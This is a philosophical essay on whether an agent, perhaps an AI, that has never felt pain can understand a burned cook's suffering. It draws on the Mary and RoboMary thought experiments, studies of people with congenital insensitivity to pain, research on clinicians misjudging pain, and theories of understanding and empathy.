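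A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a separate objection to RoboMary, the robot that colours in its own pictures. Someone who believes in non-physical facts can say that RoboMary learned one when the colouring program first ran. On this view, Dennett has only moved the discovery to before the new cameras arrive.

### Trying the same thing with pain

Suppose the informed agent is a robot with a complete pain system, but nobody has ever connected its damage sensors. It has read the cook's record and knows how its own pain system works, so it could write the values that correspond to his burns into its pain registers. If such a robot can feel pain, it would then be in pain and would no longer be an informed agent. It would have used the facts to cause the pain, but learned what pain is like by having it. After her cure, Irene could have learned the same thing by touching a hot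 stove, without knowing any science.

Now suppose a lock keeps the pain registers empty. The agent builds a model of itself, works out what a burn would have done to it, and copies those effects into itself. If Dennett and Alter are right about such states, it now knows what a burn is like without ever having felt one. Jackson's later view allows for something similar, since he thinks a false memory trace would be enough. With RoboMary's procedure, the agent can make the trace itself from what it already knows, but it needs the ability to rewrite itself as well as the facts.

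The procedure raises two problems with pain that it does not raise with colour. Seeing a tomato changes most of us very little, but a burn causes fear and a desperate wish for the pain to stop. An agent that copied all the immediate effects of a burn might therefore be suffering, even if it felt no pain. It would do better to copy the state of someone whose burn healed a year ago.

The other problem is that if computational functionalism is true and sentience can consist in computation, a model that goes through everything a robot in pain goes through may be in pain itself. The agent would then have avoided pain by making something else feel it. A simpler model would not feel pain and could still predict that the agent would withdraw its hand and complain. But the agent would then only represent being in pain, and Alter would say that it still doesn't know what pain is like.

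So if the agent produces pain in itself, it no longer relies on facts alone, and if it only represents pain, it may still lack what the cook knows. Imagining pain may be a third option, since it is neither having pain nor merely describing it. In Dennett's example about colour, Mary happens to imagine red one day, checks this against everything she knows, and then correctly picks the red circle out of three coloured ones. He points out that if imagining red counts as experiencing it, it is trivially true that nobody can know what red is like without experiencing it. Pain is a clearer case, because imagining a burn does not usually hurt. An agent could therefore imagine one without feeling pain, though it might have found the right image by luck or experiment rather than by deduction.

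All of these procedures require suitable hardware. RoboMary lacks only cameras and, in the locked version, access to its colour registers. An artificial agent might have nothing that works like a pain system, so a model would have no effects of pain to predict. An article in The Philosophical Salon makes a related point about love. It cites Patricia Churchland's suggestion that Mary might recognize red by noticing her own brain state, which her science identifies with the sensation of red. The article replies that Mary is human and has the experience when she sees a red object, but that we have no reason to think an AI would start to feel love just from having all the facts about it.

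Dennett could accept that information about love does not by itself produce love. He would object only to the further claim that no robot could have the relevant states. In his view, human beings are robots of a sort, made of smaller robots, so anyone who assumes that robots can't have colour experiences is assuming that materialism is false.

### Whether there is an inner quality to miss

Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, gives a reason to doubt what the discussion so far has assumed, that there is something definite that pain is like, which the agent either knows or doesn't. He imagines trying to prove a sceptic wrong by writing a pain program or designing a robot that feels pain. He argues that the attempt fails because the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent, so no program could satisfy it.

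We believe that pain is awful by its nature and that people cannot be wrong about whether they are in pain. But some patients on morphine say that they are still in pain and no longer mind it. Either some pain isn't awful, or these patients are wrong about being in pain. The lobotomy patients whom Hawkes and Gotten described raise the same difficulty. An engineer therefore couldn't build a robot that fitted both beliefs.

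The human nervous system does not meet this specification either, so the argument does not support the idea that people have something machines must lack. Dennett thought that scientists might eventually produce a good theory of pain, that our concept would change to fit it, and that a robot could then have pain in the revised sense. He suggested that thoughtful people would not kick such a robot in the meantime.

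If Dennett is right, nothing fits every part of the ordinary concept of pain, so we can't fault the informed agent for failing to know something that does. But a concept can contain a mistake and still apply to something. People who thought whales were fish were wrong about whales, but whales still existed. We could give up the belief that nobody can be wrong about being in pain and keep the belief that pain is awful. The cook's hands would still hurt, and we could still ask whether the agent knows what that is like.

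In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett challenged the assumption that philosophers know what they are talking about when they discuss qualia. Illusionists take a similar position. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (Loginov, 2024) defines illusionism as the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, although we are under the illusion that it does. An illusionist can agree that the cook cries out, dreads the next dressing change and sincerely believes that his pain has an awful inner quality, but denies that the pain has this quality.

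One argument for illusionism is that such qualities would be unlike anything else in nature. Only the person who has them could observe them, whereas everything else is either publicly observable or part of a theory that explains public observations. Another argument is that scientists could in principle explain our beliefs about consciousness without mentioning consciousness, and if that explanation is correct, those beliefs are unjustified. A realist may answer that we know our experiences directly. The illusionist replies that introspection represents our mental states, and any representation can be inaccurate.

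If illusionism is true, the informed agent misses no inner quality when it reads the cook's record. The agent may not share his illusion, but it knows how the illusion arises and everything the illusion leads him to say and do. Similarly, someone immune to an optical illusion could know exactly why other people see two equal lines as unequal.

David Chalmers replies that illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism were true, nobody would. François Kammerer answers that appeals to what is obvious work against purely philosophical claims but not against claims with scientific support. For example, nobody can refute astronomy by pointing out that the Sun looks no bigger than the Moon. Loginov doubts that the arguments for illusionism are nearly as strong as those for relativity or modern astronomy. But he also thinks Chalmers's argument fails, because the existence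 of phenomenal consciousness is not part of common sense.

Loginov's point affects how we should read "pain" in the argument. When a nurse says that the cook is in pain, she may have no view about phenomenal consciousness. An illusionist can agree with her and deny that illusionism implies that nobody feels pain. If "pain" has to mean a state with an inner quality, illusionism does imply this, but then the illusionist will dispute that people sometimes feel pain. So the argument doesn't quickly refute illusionism on either reading. That doesn't show that illusionism is true, and many philosophers find it incredible.

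### Imagining pain from other feelings

If there is something that pain is like, an agent that can't rewrite itself might still imagine it from other feelings. David Hume held that our simple ideas come from experience, but he allowed an exception. He described a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If the man sees the other shades in order, he will notice the gap, and Hume thought he could imagine the missing shade. Alter thinks the man could even deduce what it looks like by combining what he knows about the neighbouring shades. Someone who has seen red, white and blue separately might similarly work out from a description what an American flag looks like. But both people already know what some colours are like, unlike Mary.

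Science can also help people anticipate very unusual experiences. Paul Churchland used a neural model to predict that tiring certain cells in the visual system would produce afterimages in colours that no surface has, such as a yellow as dark as black. Pete Mandik points out that someone who knew the theory would be less surprised by these colours than someone who had only seen all the usual ones. Alter accepts that this may be so, but it does not follow that anyone could deduce what the new colours look like.

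Someone who has had a mild burn and a severe one could probably imagine a burn in between. The informed agent has had neither, so it would have to start from something less similar. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that people can learn what new experiences are like by starting from old ones and adding, removing or changing parts. She treats imagination as a skill that some people have developed much further than others, so someone better at it may be able to imagine an experience that most of us can't.

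An agent that had felt warmth, nausea and fear might imagine the warmth growing stronger in one hand, then add the unpleasantness of nausea and an urge to pull away. How close this comes to a burn depends on whether pain is made up of such parts. The IASP definition describes pain as both sensory and emotional, and pain asymbolia suggests that the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness. If the unpleasantness of a burn is the same as that of nausea, the agent already knows an important part of what the cook is feeling. But pain may be unpleasant in its own way, in which case the agent has imagined a strong, sickening warmth that is not much like a burn.

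L. A. Paul gives reasons to expect failure. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned without having an experience of that kind. Her examples range from tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, to having a child. She also imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire on the recommendation of vampire friends, who can't convey what it would be like. A person's first pain seems to be a good candidate for such an experience. If it is, Irene's years of listening to patients could not teach her what pain is like.

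Anyone who tries Kind's method also has to tell whether it has worked. The informed agent could check this better than most, because it could imagine a burn and compare its own internal state with the state of the cook's brain, as RoboMary compared its registers with those of other Mark 19s. But RoboMary was checking itself against robots of its own type, and a match with the cook would mean little unless the agent worked enough like a human being.

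Of the agents in the first section, the one that has had other feelings but no pain can try Kind's method. It may not have to imagine much beyond its own experience to understand much of the cook's suffering. If it has ever dreaded something, it has a good starting point for imagining how he feels when he lies awake before a dressing change, even if it never comes close to imagining the pain of the burn.

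An agent that has never felt anything cannot use the method, because it has no experiences to alter or combine. It would have to rewrite itself, which it could do only if its hardware were capable of the right states. If nobody knows whether an agent can feel, nobody knows whether it can use the method. A vivid description of a burn would not show that the agent can do either, since it could have put the description together from what burned people have said.

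## What people who have never felt pain understand about it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, have known fear, grief and boredom but have never felt pain. Irene, the imagined scientist, had this condition until she was cured. Real patients know far fewer facts about pain than she did, but researchers can ask them how much pain other people are in and compare their answers with those of people who have felt pain.

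### Life without pain

Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a chapter from a doctor's book about the senses, describes Paul, a thirty-four-year-old man. Nerve cells send signals by opening channels that let in sodium, and one kind of channel, Nav1.7, is especially common in the pathways that carry pain signals. Paul inherited a faulty gene for this channel from each parent, so he has no working Nav1.7 channels and the usual signals of injury never reach his brain. He thinks he has broken bones hundreds of times. As children, he and his sister used to hold their hands against the hot glass of a gas fire because they liked to hear their skin sizzle.

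Paul does have other sensations. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, people with the condition can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but cannot sense that a drink is burning their tongue. Paul once ate five chillies in a restaurant after a single bite had left his friend sweating. He felt the heat but did not find it unpleasant.

Paul says he has trouble showing empathy to someone in pain. "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself," he said. Steven Pete, who has broken 70 bones, told a reporter something similar. Hayasaki (2018) writes in *Pain Relievers* that Pete cannot fathom an ache or a pinch, let alone the nerve pain that keeps other people awake at night.

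Both men have suffered emotionally. Several of Paul's relatives have died, and he describes his grief much as anyone else would. Pete feels emotional pain too, according to MEL Magazine's *What It's Like When Your Body Can't Feel Pain*. Both resemble the agent that has had other feelings and lacks only physical pain. If Paul visited the burned cook, he could recognize from his own life the man's dread of losing his restaurant. He would have difficulty understanding only the pain of the burns.

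No patient resembles an agent that has never felt anything, though Jo Cameron comes a little closer than Paul. Attia's *What if you never felt pain or anxiety* discusses a newspaper report that Cameron, at 71, had never felt pain, anxiety, depression or fear. But if she has ever been happy, bored or hungry, she still has experiences she could draw on to understand suffering.

Some patients may have felt pain after all. The article *Congenital insensitivity to pain* on Kris Yotam's wiki mentions a 2019 paper that calls the condition's name a misnomer and suggests that patients may feel kinds of pain that do not begin with nociception, even if they cannot classify them correctly. If so, studies of these patients are weaker evidence about people who have never felt pain than they seem.

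### Judging pain from words, faces and injuries

When Paul says he finds pain hard to understand, he may mean that he does not know what it feels like, that he misjudges how much pain other people are in, or that their pain does not move him. The second possibility is the easiest to test in experiments with patients.

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared patients who have never felt pain with people who feel pain normally, using three kinds of task. In one, participants heard or read descriptions of painful situations and rated how painful each would be. The patients' ratings did not differ from those of the controls. In another, participants looked at faces and judged whether the person was in pain, and the two groups' judgments were very similar.

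The groups watched video clips of people being injured in which nobody grimaced or cried out, so they had only the injury itself to go by. The patients gave significantly lower ratings than the controls, and their ratings varied more from one patient to another. The patients also reacted less strongly to the clips.

These results fit together given what each task requires. Someone who has never been in pain has still heard people talk about it all his life, so he knows that shutting a finger in a door is supposed to be agony and can give the right answer when he comes across those words again. He has also seen many grimaces and learned what they mean. A silent film of an injury has neither words nor a grimace to guide him. A control can think back to something similar that happened to her, but if Paul thinks back to his own burns, he will remember enjoying them, which wrongly suggests that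 burns are harmless fun.

The informed agent would not have this difficulty, because it knows how millions of people have rated all kinds of injuries. It could predict the controls' ratings of the clips more accurately than the controls could predict one another's. The patients lacked facts as well as feelings, and more facts might have corrected their ratings. Their low ratings are therefore weak evidence that the agent would fail to understand the cook.

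By the same reasoning, their good performance with words and faces does not show that they know what pain is like. They had to judge whether other people were in pain, or how much, and a person can do that without knowing how pain feels. If Paul hears that a man has spilled burning oil on his hands and rates the pain at nine out of ten, he is right about its severity but may have no idea what a nine feels like. The results do show that someone can learn a good deal about when and how much other people hurt without ever having felt pain.

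### Why empathy mattered more to the patients

Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they respond to other people's feelings. Patients who said they respond more strongly attributed more pain to others, both from faces and from filmed injuries, but the researchers found no such relation among the controls. *Empathie et douleur* (Danziger, 2013) adds that patients with low scores greatly underestimated the pain in the films, while those with high scores judged it correctly.

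Danziger thinks the controls did not need much empathy for this task. A person who has shut her finger in a door can judge that it hurts even if she does not care about the stranger in the film. A patient has to imagine the stranger's situation and connect it with something he has felt, such as fear or loss. Danziger thinks empathy drives patients to make this effort, so a patient who lacks it sees a crushed finger but does not work out that it hurts.

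The result also has less interesting possible explanations. The patients' ratings of the films varied more than the controls' did, which makes a relation with empathy easier to detect. People who describe themselves as empathic may also simply give higher ratings whenever they see somebody hurt. This might make little difference among controls, who already know that a crushed finger hurts, but it would raise patients' ratings that would otherwise be too low, so the patients would look more accurate without understanding the pain any better.

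If Danziger is right, the patients were using something like Amy Kind's method of starting from familiar feelings. Their success would give her view some support, since it would show that imagination can lead people to the right judgement about a feeling they have never had. But the test checked only the patients' ratings, not whether they had imagined the right feeling. A patient who thought of a crushed finger as a sort of terrible grief might rate the pain correctly and still be quite wrong about how it feels.

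### What the brain scans show

Two areas of the brain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, are active when we are in pain and usually become more active when we see somebody else in pain. Some researchers infer that we understand another person's pain by automatically simulating it with our own pain system, a process they call mirror matching. If the theory is correct, people who have never felt pain should show much less activity in these areas when they see someone else hurt.

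Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this prediction in 2009. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that they scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy controls. The participants saw body parts in painful situations and faces expressing pain. One picture showed a finger caught in a pair of shears, according to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*. Both areas responded in the patients much as they did in the controls, although Danziger said his team had expected a huge difference between the groups.

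The researchers concluded that activity in these areas may reflect how upsetting the picture is, and need not come from the observer's own pain system. The same areas respond to grief and to being left out, which the patients have experienced, and Jarrett suggests that they may have drawn on such feelings. Gerrans describes a similar finding about people born without a limb. When these people see someone else hurt that limb, areas involved in emotional empathy respond. The researchers who studied them thought that these people understood the pain by inference.

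Other results in the 2009 study differed between the groups. Controls with more activity in the insula and cingulate cortex also showed more physical arousal, which suggests that their bodies were involved in the response. The patients showed no such link. However, patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in areas along the middle of the brain that people use to take someone else's perspective, while activity there was only weakly related to empathy among controls. Danziger thinks this supports his view that patients reach their judgements by emotional work. But with 13 people in each group, a correlation can easily arise by chance or depend on two or three unusual people, so these findings need to be confirmed in larger samples.

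Supporters of mirror matching can accept that patients manage without it and still hold that other people rely on it. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, give them some evidence. An anaesthetist hypnotized healthy volunteers to make their right hands less sensitive to pain. The volunteers could then bear a temperature about 1.3 degrees higher before saying that it hurt. Pictures of injured hands normally produced strong responses in their insula, amygdala and other areas involved in pain, but the researchers found no significant response there when the volunteers were hypnotized. If dulling a person's own pain also dulls her response to other people's, the two presumably have something in common. But the volunteers' task was to press a button when they saw a left hand, so we do not know whether hypnosis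 changed how much pain they thought the people in the pictures were in.

A 2021 experiment, reported in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, points the other way. Researchers rubbed an inactive gel on the right hands of 45 volunteers and led them to believe it was a painkiller. The volunteers' right hands then hurt less than their left. The researchers predicted that the volunteers would also see less pain in pictures of right hands than of left hands, but they found no such difference in ratings or brain activity. This counts against the idea that we simulate another person's injury in the matching part of our own body. But a person's own pain may still be linked more generally to her response to others' pain, because a general change would affect her response to pictures of both hands equally.

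A further study makes it doubtful that we can learn much about pain from these brain areas. Tim Cocks, writing on a website for pain specialists, quotes a letter in *JAMA Neurology* describing how researchers pressed objects that would normally hurt against two people with congenital insensitivity to pain. Neither person felt any pain, but both showed normal activity across the whole set of areas that researchers often call the "pain matrix". One of the researchers commented that such activity is therefore not sufficient evidence that someone is in pain, and that the best way to find out is still to ask. The study was very small, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that anyone with this activity must be in pain.

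So if Paul's insula responds when he sees the cook's hands, he does not necessarily feel anything like the cook's pain. He may still understand it, since his insula may be doing the same thing as the controls' insulas. Scans can help explain how patients reach their judgements, but the dispute about the informed agent is over whether it knows what pain is like, and a pattern of brain activity that occurs both with and without pain cannot settle that.

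### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind are in a similar position with colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people understand more about colour than John Locke supposed. He thought that they might learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour. Blind participants agreed with one another less than sighted ones did about the colours of particular things. But they gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do, and made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects from an imaginary island, such as whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour.

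Blind people can thus have a good grasp of how colour works in the world and reason about cases nobody has described to them. They learn this largely from conversation, as Paul learned about the pain of a trapped finger. This does not show that they know what yellow looks like. Jackson would say they are in Mary's position, except that she knows more science.

Pain differs from colour in a way that may help Paul. Everyone has some unpleasant feelings, which may have a good deal in common with pain, but a person blind from birth has no visual experience to start from in understanding yellow. On the subject of colour, then, the blind participants are more like an agent that has never felt anything, and they still understood a great deal about it.

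### Misjudging pain one has felt

Almost everyone who works in a hospital has been in pain, yet doctors and nurses often misjudge how much pain their patients are in. Danziger describes a study in an emergency department where patients rated their own pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, and the nurses about to treat them rated it at 4.2. In another study, family doctors estimated the pain of 738 patients from 0 to 100. In 37% of cases, the doctor's estimate was more than 20 points below the patient's own rating.

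Doctors can make these errors even when they have information about a patient's pain. In one experiment, doctors read invented case histories of people with sciatica that included each patient's own rating of the pain. The doctors still gave lower estimates, especially when the patient reported severe pain and the scan showed no slipped disc. In a different study, doctors in Israel rated the pain of Bedouin women in labour lower than that of Jewish women, although the two groups reported similar levels. For a long time, surgeons operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic because they took the babies' cries for automatic reactions. All these doctors presumably knew what pain was like, but this knowledge was not enough for them to judge how much pain somebody else was in, or to believe people who told them.

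Seeing a lot of pain in others does not reliably help either. Danziger reports that relatives of people with chronic pain were better than a control group at judging pain from faces, but physiotherapists who treated such patients clearly underestimated it. Both groups had seen a great deal of pain, so the difference may have more to do with how they were used to responding to it. Danziger wonders whether some clinicians become "professional" insensitives by trying to be objective.

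People also seem to understand pain less well once it stops. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) asked volunteers to judge interrogation methods that cause pain or distress. Those who were experiencing a mild version of the same discomfort at the time were more likely to call a method torture. The paper argues that this was because the others underestimated the pain, not because the volunteers in discomfort exaggerated it. The others had surely been cold or tired before, but remembering that it was unpleasant was apparently not enough for them to judge how bad it was. Similarly, *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation* (2025) found that volunteers who received painful electric shocks gave higher empathy ratings to pictures of people in pain, but not to other pictures.

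This matters for Jackson's suggestion about memory traces, because someone may keep enough of a trace to recognize pain when it returns but not enough to appreciate how bad pain is when they aren't feeling it. An agent with a copy of a typical person's trace might therefore also tend to underestimate pain. It could correct for this by consulting its records, as people could if they were willing.

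Having come through a hardship can even make people less sympathetic. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015), people who had endured a hardship such as bullying or unemployment judged somebody who failed to cope with it more harshly than did people who had never faced it or were still facing it. But they were more favourable than people without the experience towards someone who was managing to cope. The researchers' explanation is that people who have got over something come to think of it as easier to get over. If the cook begged the nurses to stop, a fellow patient with healed burns might be harder on him than a visitor who had never been burned. However, these studies mostly concern emotional distress, and they measure how people judge someone's conduct, not how well they know what he is feeling. *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect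 the Expression of Empathy* (2021), which is closer to that question, found that people who had been through a painful experience of their own were not necessarily more accurate about another person's emotional pain.

People who are in pain for years may have less attention to spare for others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal injury with 15 healthy controls. The injured participants scored lower on a standard empathy questionnaire, averaging 55 against 68. Those who rated their long-term pain as more unpleasant tended to report less concern for other people. Both groups also sorted photographs of a hand, as quickly as possible, by whether a needle or a cotton bud was touching it. The injured group was slower when it was a needle, taking about 0.94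 seconds on average against 0.79 for the controls, but there was no significant difference when it was a cotton bud.

Chronic pain may not be the cause of these differences. The injured participants had also lost movement and feeling in part of their bodies, and the study had no group with the injury but without the pain. A 2019 study by Guadagni and colleagues found that people with spinal injuries scored higher than controls on the part of the same questionnaire about seeing things from another person's point of view, where Galli's injured participants scored lower. Galli and her colleagues reply that the earlier study did not take chronic pain into account. Both of Galli's groups almost always identified which photographs showed something painful, so if chronic pain changed the injured participants, it changed how they responded to other people's pain and not whether they recognized it.

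## How understanding differs from having all the facts

The emergency nurses had felt pain themselves but still rated their patients' pain far too low. Knowing the facts about something does not guarantee understanding it either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorizes many facts from a textbook but understands very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a great deal but knows almost nothing.

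Understanding differs from having all the facts partly because people can know facts one at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, someone can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, without knowing why or when it will stop. To understand even a spilled cup of coffee, she has to connect it with something else, such as the knee that knocked the table. Modern philosophers of knowledge mostly neglected understanding until Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig argued, around the end of the twentieth century, that it is an achievement in its own right.

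### Understanding an event, a subject and a person

When the cook cries out twelve minutes into Tuesday's dressing change, a student nurse who wants to understand why must at least be right about the cause. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man who thinks an arsonist burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burned down. But being right may not be enough. Bradford Skow points out that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it had been in acid, and still not understand why it turned red. According to Grimm's *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, understanding also requires a grasp of what the difference between this outcome and another depended on. The nurse has to see what made this dressing change go the way it did rather than some other way, and not just believe a true statement about it or accept the statement from a reliable colleague.

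Understanding of this kind comes in degrees, although philosophers disagree about where it starts. If it always required knowing the mechanism, most of what we ordinarily call understanding would not count. A person chopping onions seems to understand why her eyes are watering without knowing any chemistry. Some philosophers say she does understand, but not very much.

To understand a whole subject such as burn medicine, one must grasp how its many pieces of information bear on one another. Not all of that information has to be true. Elgin describes a child of about seven who thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child understands evolution better than one who thinks that humans never evolved. Zagzebski goes further and suggests that the truth can hinder understanding. For most purposes, we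 understand falling objects better if we ignore the pull of everything except the earth.

A longer record may not always bring better understanding. A surgeon with a simple picture of how burned skin sensitizes the nerves around it may understand a cook's burned hands better than a trainee overwhelmed by readings from every nerve fibre. An agent that knows all the facts presumably would not be overwhelmed, so the extra detail would not hinder its understanding.

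*Explicating objectual understanding* proposes that a person must be committed to a theory of a subject to understand it. How well she understands the subject then depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how good her grounds are for holding it. An agent that knows all the facts about suffering could hardly do better on the last two, so any doubt about its understanding concerns how well it can use its theory.

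Kvanvig's examples of what people can understand include both the president and politics, so understanding a person might be one case of understanding a subject. The cook's sister knows how his pride, his temper and his fear of debt affect one another, and she understands him better than the nurses do. Philosophers in the tradition of Wilhelm Dilthey and R. G. Collingwood think that understanding a person also involves seeing the world as that person sees it.

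Philosophers also dispute whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, which the reader's dyslexia happens to turn into truths. Kvanvig thinks the reader could come to understand the subject this way, although such luck would prevent him from knowing it. Grimm (2006) replies in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that this kind of luck prevents understanding too. The informed agent did not get its facts by luck, so on either view luck does not rule out its understanding.

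### A complete record without grasp

Elgin and others describe grasp as an ability. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and say what would happen if a part changed. Grimm compares the mechanic's mental picture to a map of variables joined by arrows, where changing one value changes others further along. Robert Nozick said that an explanation shows a thing's actual connections, whereas understanding places it in a network of possibilities.

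An agent could know everything that happened to a patient without understanding what caused what. Suppose it can recite every entry in a cook's medical record for Tuesday. The nurse gave him morphine at 9:50 and began changing the dressing on his left hand at 10:00. At 10:12, his pulse was 118 and he cried out. His doctor asks what would have happened if the nurse had waited another 15 minutes or given him a different drug. The record doesn't cover this because neither happened. The agent might notice that the cook's pulse and pain have risen together at every dressing change. But if that was all it knew, it couldn't tell the doctor whether a drug that slows the heart would help. The drug would lower his pulse but leave his hands about as sore as before. To know this, the agent would need to understand that the pain raises his pulse.

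The informed agent knows every third-person fact, including that pain raises the pulse and, arguably, what would have happened if the nurse had waited. Alison Hills gives a reason to think that knowing such connections still falls short of understanding. Someone can accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how the second claim supports the first. She can't do much with the connection, such as draw further conclusions from it, and adding it to the list of facts she knows doesn't give her that ability.

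Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan doubt that this ability is special. Khalifa thinks that understanding why something happened means knowing a correct explanation of it, and that this involves the ordinary abilities scientists use to test hypotheses. On his view, an agent that really knew why the cook cried out would also understand why.

The dispute is hard to settle for an agent that has all the facts. The usual test of grasp is whether someone can handle a new case, and no case would be new to an agent that had stored the answer to every question about what would have happened. But treatments can vary in endlessly many ways, and no finite memory could store an answer for each. Any agent that could actually exist would have to work out most of the answers from something more compact, which is what Elgin and Grimm call grasping. So if an agent can say how the cook would respond to any treatment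 anyone suggests, it seems fair to grant that it grasps how his pain depends on other things, since stored answers alone would not be enough.

### Understanding what one has never undergone

An astrophysicist can explain why a massive star burns out sooner than a small one and predict what would happen to either if it lost half its mass. Being a star would not help her understand this, because understanding means following connections like these, and she can follow them from the outside.

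The star is an easy case, because a star presumably has no experiences. An obstetrician who has never been pregnant is a better test. He can understand why a labour has slowed, why the woman now feels the pain mostly in her back, and what an epidural would change. The woman is in pain but may be unable to explain any of this.

Suffering might still be an exception, because the rest of it seems to depend partly on how it feels. The cook dreads Wednesday because of how Tuesday felt. The agent's map links pain to the burned skin that causes it and the dread that follows, but the agent does not know what being in pain is like. Perhaps it does not need to know this to understand suffering. Physicists know electric charge only by what it does, and nobody concludes that they fail to understand lightning. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows charge in any other way, while the cook knows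 his pain in a way that the agent does not.

How much this matters depends on what the agent is trying to understand. To understand why the cook cried out, it has to follow the connections between causes and effects, which it can do without knowing what pain is like. Understanding pain itself may take more, if what pain is like is part of the subject. A chemist with no sense of taste or smell could predict exactly how a wine would change after five more years in the cask, but many people would still hesitate to say she understood wine.

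### Understanding a person from within

Dilthey (1833–1911) thought that the human sciences, such as history, differ from the natural sciences because they deal with lived experience, which includes a person's emotions and choices as well as his beliefs. On Frederick Beiser's reading, Dilthey held that we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see its place in what he thinks makes life worth living. For example, a dressing change may be worse for a cook with burned hands than for another patient with identical burns, because each time the gauze comes off the cook checks whether he will be able to hold a knife again.

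Collingwood thought that we can map people's thoughts from the outside and also re-enact them. Suppose a cook in pain refuses his morphine, and the agent traces this to a meeting with his bank that afternoon. To re-enact the decision, the agent would have to reason as he did, "The bank may close the restaurant, so I need a clear head, and I can stand two hours of this pain." An agent that has never felt pain can follow most of that reasoning. But the last step depends on how the pain feels, and the agent can at best substitute a number for that.

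The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a psychologist who has worked out perfectly how Abraham Lincoln's hopes, fears and beliefs depended on one another. Some philosophers would say that she still lacks an important kind of understanding, of what it was like to be Lincoln and to see the world as he did. They could still accept that she understands him in another way.

Some philosophers add that a person cannot have certain concepts, or cannot master them, without the relevant experience, and chronic pain is one of their examples. Stephen Turner describes a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word, but on this view she will apply it unreliably because she has not had the experiences that go with it. Danziger's patients are evidence against the claim of unreliability in the case of pain, since they did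 about as well as the controls when they had words or faces to rely on.

Olivia Bailey (2022) defends a related view in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*. By empathy she means imagining another person's perspective in an emotionally charged way, and she argues that it is the only source of what she calls humane understanding, the direct apprehension that someone else's emotions are intelligible. A psychiatrist may know that patients often dread dressing changes, and even which brain circuits are involved. But when the cook's sister imagines lying in his bed at three in the morning, she sees why a person in his place would feel that dread.

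If Bailey is right, an agent that feels nothing cannot have humane understanding of anyone, because it has no emotions to bring to what it imagines. An agent that has been afraid could have humane understanding of the cook's dread, and so could Paul, who has never felt pain but has grieved. It is less clear that humane understanding applies to the pain of the burn itself, because pain, unlike dread or despair, doesn't make sense or fail to make sense in a person's situation. Having felt pain may matter to this kind of understanding mainly because pain is what the cook is afraid of.

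### Whether empathy is only a route

A critic can agree that taking up someone's perspective teaches us a lot about him but deny that it is part of understanding him. John Greco distinguishes what we understand from the vehicle by which we come to understand it. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle, but someone who learned the streets by walking them understands the same layout without it. The cook's sister imagines lying awake and realizes that he needs company at night more than a stronger sedative. The agent reaches the same conclusion from three weeks of records. The critic says that if they can both answer the same questions about him, they understand the same thing.

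Perspective-taking is also an unreliable way to understand someone. Positivist thinkers such as the sociologist Theodore Abel and the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that people too easily project their own concerns onto others. They also pointed out that reliving an experience does not explain it, since a person can live through events without understanding why they happened. Hans-Georg Gadamer doubted that anyone can fully leave their own outlook behind. The sister can't trust her sense that she understands, either. Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding, and Frank Keil's work suggests that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground when they don't.

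All of this is a reason to check what empathy seems to teach us, but it does not show that empathy is only a route to understanding. Someone with no sense of humour could learn from enough recordings of audiences which jokes work and which changes of wording would ruin them. He still would not get the jokes, and more recordings would not help, because finding a joke funny is part of getting it. Bailey could similarly say that feeling some of the cook's dread is part of apprehending directly how much sense it makes. The critic will answer that this only adds a feeling to an understanding that was already complete.

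The comparison with the map works well for questions such as why the cook cannot sleep and what would help him, because any reliable way of answering them will do. It works less well against Bailey. To refute her, the critic would have to show that someone could reach the same apprehension by inference, and the agent can predict as well as the sister does without showing that.

### The Chinese room

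So far we have assumed that the agent at least understands the sentences in its files. John Searle argued that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. His immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate it, but a person can infer that he did not, and the programs could give the same answer.

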